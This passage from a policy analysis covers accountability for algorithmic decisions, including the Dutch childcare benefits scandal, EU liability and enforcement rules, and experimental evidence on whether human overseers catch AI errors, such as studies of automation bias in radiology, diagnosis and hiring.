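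Software was only part of the cause. From 2013 the authority scored applications for risk using a model that learned from past cases, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, received no information about why the scores were high.

This arrangement had a human in the loop, so it would have satisfied any clause that required only that. A rule that reviewers must understand a score, like the one in Article 14, might have exposed the use of nationality much earlier. Such a rule would not have softened the all-or-nothing approach, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

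In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on about 230 families whose allowances the tax authority had stopped, found that it had treated them unfairly, and recommended compensation. An ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding, and most of these parents waited years for their money. The data protection authority could impose penalties, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The fine equalled about €106 for each of the 26,000 parents, but one part of the state paid it to another, and the parents received none of it.

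### What each means of enforcement can do

| Means | Who can start it | What the organisation risks | What the injured person gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badges and self-assessment | The organisation | Its badge | Nothing |
| Procurement conditions | The public body that buys the system | The contract | Nothing directly |
| Data protection penalties | A regulator, often after a complaint | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (GDPR), or 5 million riyals (Saudi Arabia) | Perhaps a corrected record or a new decision |
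| AI Act fines for breaching oversight duties | National authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Nothing directly |
| Compensation claims | The injured person, or sometimes a group | Damages, without a fixed ceiling in most systems | Money |

The Saudi badges reward organisations that already want to comply. Procurement conditions are stronger, because a supplier that sells to many departments may apply them to all its customers. However, a department that relies on a system is reluctant to cancel the contract, and it cannot enforce the conditions on behalf of a private bank's customers.

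Fines can change a company's behaviour because the sums are large, but they work less well on governments, which were responsible for both scandals. Under the GDPR and the AI Act, each EU country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, and taxpayers pay any such fines.

Compensation claims are the only means in the table that reliably pay the victim, but they are slow and expensive. The average Robodebt demand was about A$4,100, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A group action made the claims worth bringing. Under the GDPR, a person can claim for distress as well as financial loss, but must prove the harm.

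### Compensation in the EU: one law that failed and one that starts now

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach had influenced the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and did so later that year.

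The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and now covers AI and other software (LexBlog, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Software no longer has to be part of a physical product to be covered (Gibson Dunn, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries, including Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), still give 9 December because a correction to the text moved the date by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day adds that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. By about August 2026, only Hungary,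 Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and five countries had made no known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The dead patient's family would have to prove that the ranking software was defective and that the defect caused his death. To help them, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan a lower threshold than "excessive". But if he had a 60% chance of surviving with the bed and 45% without it, the main uncertainty is medical, and even a perfect understanding of the software wouldn't remove it.

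The directive also limits the moral crumple zone, because a manufacturer's liability towards the victim doesn't shrink when a third party contributed to the harm. The software maker can't reduce what it owes the family by arguing that the doctor should have overridden the software, though it may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

The directive doesn't help the refused borrower or the phone customer, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on their own. The EU's strictest liability rule therefore excludes many of the harms that AI ethics principles were written to prevent, such as an unfair refusal. The withdrawn proposal would have made some claims for these harms easier, but for now the GDPR is the main EU-wide route.

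### Is soft law good enough?

Supporters of soft law can point to its speed. Singapore revised its guidance on AI agents within four months, while the EU's oversight duties, proposed in 2021, don't apply yet. A legislature that acts early may also choose the wrong duty and then be stuck with it. CMS describes Saudi Arabia as deliberately prioritizing soft law over statutes.

Soft law can also reach more countries than binding law. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU support the OECD's guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, according to the OECD's *AI risks and incidents*. So many governments would be unlikely to have agreed on a binding text with penalties. Organisations may also be more honest under soft law, since a hospital is likelier to record its near misses if the record can't lead to a fine.

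Robodebt and the Dutch scandal also show that binding law isn't sufficient, since officials in both cases misapplied statutes for years. Opponents of soft law can answer that both governments finally acted because of pressure they couldn't ignore, from courts in Australia and parliament in the Netherlands. The Dutch ombudsman's report was a fair test of non-binding accountability, and most of the families still didn't have their money after it.

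The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Nobody yet knows how many AI rankings a tired doctor can check properly in an hour, and guidance that a regulator can rewrite in four months suits that question better than a statute. The question of who compensates the family after a wrong ranking is old, and car owners have had to insure against a similar liability for decades. Saudi Arabia could keep all seven of its principles as guidance and still require hospitals and banks to carry insurance for the harm their AI systems do.

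## Whether human overseers catch errors

Human oversight helps only if people notice when a machine's answer is wrong. Researchers have often tested this and found that many people miss these errors. People also reject correct answers, so letting someone override a system can make its results worse.

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 rankings a year and gets 20 of them wrong. A doctor corrects 10 of those 20 but also overturns 30 correct rankings. She has caught half the errors, but the hospital ends up with 40 wrong rankings instead of 20. The hospital still complies with any rule that a doctor must be able to override the software.

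### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are guidance, and ten concern two controversial kinds of American risk score, used in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorts the documents by the kind of human involvement they call for.

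| What the policy requires | Documents | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on significant decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can avoid the limits by adding a token reviewer |
| A person with discretion to depart from the software | 14 | People are bad at judging when to depart from it |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and training doesn't remove over-reliance |

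Green cites his own and other researchers' experiments and field studies, which show people both trusting algorithms too much and wrongly overriding them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and in several places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

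He also thinks the task is close to impossible. An agency typically buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

But an overseer who predicts no better than the software on average may still catch errors by knowing something the software doesn't, such as that the unpaid bill belongs to a cousin. Green mentions such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child neglect. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These workers had the caller's account and the family's records, and many overseers of credit scores would not have information like this.

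Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that any score that can needs to be accurate and fair before a judge sees it.

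Green defines human oversight as judgement exercised when a system makes a particular prediction or decision. His evidence therefore applies most directly to a human in the loop, and much less to a supervisor who watches error rates and can shut a system down.

### Following a wrong answer

Radiologists are a good test of automation bias because they have the training that most policymakers hope overseers will have. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

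The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The very experienced ones did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, though the run of correct answers at the start may have encouraged the radiologists to trust them.

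Two experiments from 2025 are more relevant to today's language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

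If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on each. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice. The trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better with no AI. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make the errors harmless.

The other experiment, reported by Wilson and colleagues in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants' CVs of matched quality alongside simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Those who first took a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit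 the stereotype. The test is easy to give, but its effect was modest, and the participants were not professional recruiters.

### Professionals who were told about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did recruit professionals for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 1,411 people in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Of these studies, it comes closest to what the EU's AI Act expects of an overseer.

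To get real applicants, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained two kinds of model to predict the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" kind left both out and was somewhat less accurate.

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from the fair AI, advice from the generic AI, or no advice. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers also told those using the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

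The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper by the same team, calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

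The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, it became a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A small influence was enough to change the balance between men and women because the professionals had no strong preference to begin with. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one.

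Bankers advised by the generic system earned 110 points on average, but would have earned 120 by always taking its advice. The real advantage of always following the AI is probably smaller, because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants that the bankers later chose from.

Oversight in an ordinary office may work less well than these results suggest, for two reasons. The researchers excluded about a third of the people who started the experiment because they failed questions that checked whether they understood it, and a bank can't always do the same with its staff. The researchers also told participants plainly which system discriminated, whereas most overseers would have to work that out.

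The task was also harder because participants never learned whether their choices had been good and were paid for performance, with no bonus for fairness. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

### Adding a person to a better machine

The widest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

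Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare experiments with different scoring. That is a fairly large gain, but the combinations did worse than the better of the two partners, human or AI, by 0.23. On average, a user would have got better results by using the stronger partner alone.

The effect of combining humans with AI depended on which was stronger. When humans were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

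| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. On 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270 errors, and a human working with it would make 310. The humans must have corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but they introduced 40 more than they corrected. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2023, so AI probably now outperforms people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where giving humans the final decision did the most damage.

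Explanations and confidence scores, which official texts often recommend, made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. The combinations did worse at choosing between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, than at creative tasks such as writing or drawing. In creative tasks they did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

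A policy of human oversight can be justified even if it lowers average accuracy. The hospital's doctor might make a few ordinary rankings slightly worse and still prevent one that would have killed someone. A legislator could reasonably accept that trade, but average accuracy doesn't measure whether the doctor prevents such errors.

### Which experiments test oversight

| Study | What the researchers measured | How close it is to oversight in the policies |
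| --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Whether experts reject a wrong suggestion | Close for a human in the loop, apart from the high error rate |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosis with planted errors in the AI's advice | Close, and the doctors had training, but nobody worked without AI |
| Wilson and colleagues | Whether people copy a biased recommendation | Partly, since the participants weren't professionals |
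| Gaudeul and colleagues | Discrimination by professionals who could ignore the AI | Close to the AI Act's aim of protecting rights, but nobody was given the job of preventing discrimination |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Average performance of a human and an AI together | Something else, because it doesn't separate errors caught from errors added |

All five studies concern a person who sees a recommendation and then decides. None tests a human on the loop, who has to notice a failure among thousands of decisions and stop the system. The Saudi requirement that authorised users be able to intervene, and most of Article 14 of the AI Act, depend on people being able to do this. Boredom is a bigger danger in this role, since nothing may go wrong for weeks.

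### What an effective overseer needs

One reply to Green is that these experiments put people in positions where nobody could do the job well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet, on the assumption that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition.
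- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may not manage.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone who dislikes the applicants whom a fair system ranks highly does not.

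Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an overseer who can't understand the output or has no time to act is not morally responsible for the harm, which is an argument against blaming that person. The four conditions are a conceptual scheme, and nobody has yet shown what share of errors an organisation that meets them catches. They are useful mainly for working out why oversight fails. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could choose freely and knew how the system worked, but they lacked feedback on their choices and had a reason to put performance before fairness.

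Sterz and colleagues also explain why a better system can be harder to oversee. When software is almost always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, and they become careless after a long period without trouble. The overseer of a model that makes one serious mistake in 2,000 decisions gets almost no practice at spotting such mistakes.

Overseers may also lose other skills. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, but AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this at four Polish centres that used AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so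 a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

Several changes have helped in experiments:

- **Deciding first.** Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide before they saw it, with 199 participants. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The participants most disliked the designs that worked best.
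- **Practising on failures.** Training that confronts people with the system's mistakes can help them recognise such mistakes later, as Sterz and colleagues report. Green's evidence is that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.
- **Sending people fewer cases.** Some systems give a set of possible answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely.

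Letting the software decide its most confident cases by itself, including those it gets wrong, conflicts with UNESCO's rule for grave decisions. But for a bank with 10,000 refusals to check, it may be the only realistic way to give each difficult case enough time.

Overseers' motivation is harder to engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which is based on workshops, extends the four conditions to the design of the job and the interface, and argues that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. Accountability requirements can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues warn that if overseers have to file a report whenever they override a system, some will let a doubtful result stand to avoid the report.

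### Checking the overseers

Green proposes that agencies stop treating the human overseer as the main safeguard. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify it in writing, addressing whether it should use an algorithm at all and whether people can in fact oversee it. The agency would first run experiments with lay people, then with its own staff, and would monitor overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

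His proposal also depends on the kind of decision. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, it could mostly decide alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless evidence shows that the algorithm helps them.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts much of this but worries that testing can create false certainty. An agency can count injuries, but people disagree about what a fair loan decision is, so an experiment can't simply measure whether overseers protect fairness. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by building in distrust of the people who run them.

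Laux separates overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor weighing a diagnosis, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He suggests six principles for their institutions: justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability to courts, and transparency. For example, an auditor whom a developer pays has a reason to be lenient if they hope to be hired again, so developers should have to change auditors regularly, although each new auditor then has to learn the system from the beginning.

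Group decisions have drawbacks too, because members can copy one another's mistakes. Laux argues that the EU's rule requiring two people to confirm a biometric match may deter dishonesty, but that there should be at least three if the purpose is better judgement. A group of two is almost always too small to gain from pooling opinions.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the Joint Research Centre's experiment. It recommends guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment supports the conclusion better than the recommendations, since the researchers didn't test whether any of these measures would have reduced discrimination.

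### The official texts against the evidence

| Provision | What it asks for | How it fits the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO's final human determination | A human decision in grave cases | Asks only that a person decide |
| SDAIA's clause on irreparable decisions | Oversight at hand | Asks only that a person be available |
| Canada's Directive, top two levels | A human final decision, with staff training | Better than presence alone, but no test of whether officers catch errors |
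| SDAIA's checklist on over-reliance | Preventing excessive trust, partly through human intervention | Right problem, doubtful remedy, no measurement |
| AI Act, developer's duty on automation bias | Enabling overseers to stay aware of it | Awareness alone is weak |
| AI Act, deployer's duty | Competence, training, authority and support | Matches much of what Sterz and colleagues look for, without setting any minimum |
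| AI Act, biometric matches | Two separate confirmations | Keeps judgements independent of each other, but both people still see the match |
| Singapore's advice on AI agents | Short requests, and audits of how approvers behave | Closest to what Green and the Joint Research Centre recommend |

The Saudi checklist's item on interface design is its closest match to the evidence. An organisation could meet it by having staff record their own view before the AI's suggestion appears, but SDAIA doesn't require this, so adding a warning message could also be enough. The 2026 Saudi risk framework is more promising because each safeguard needs a measure of success, which an organisation could get from an experiment.

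A Saudi ministry that already has staff review all generative AI output could test at little cost how many errors they catch, for example by planting 50 errors among 1,000 drafts. If the reviewers caught 15, they would have missed 70% of them, and the ministry could change the workload or the interface and test again. It would also have to count the correct drafts that reviewers introduced mistakes into.

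Singapore's advice avoids one of the problems that Sterz and colleagues describe. If approvers must give a written reason whether they approve or reject, approving doesn't save them effort.

The EU AI Act's duty on automation bias falls on developers, and Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act names only this psychological problem, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases also matter. They also point out that Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but not its input. For example, a lender may know what a credit score of 410 means but not that it was based on someone else's debt.

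*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, accepts that oversight remains necessary but objects to the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement, access to information and institutional responsibility. The draft European standard on oversight could correct some of them. If its final section on testing for automation bias calls for trials with real staff and planted errors, a bank could learn how many wrong refusals its overseers miss before the duties begin in December 2027. If the standard only requires awareness of the bias, a training slide might be enough to comply.
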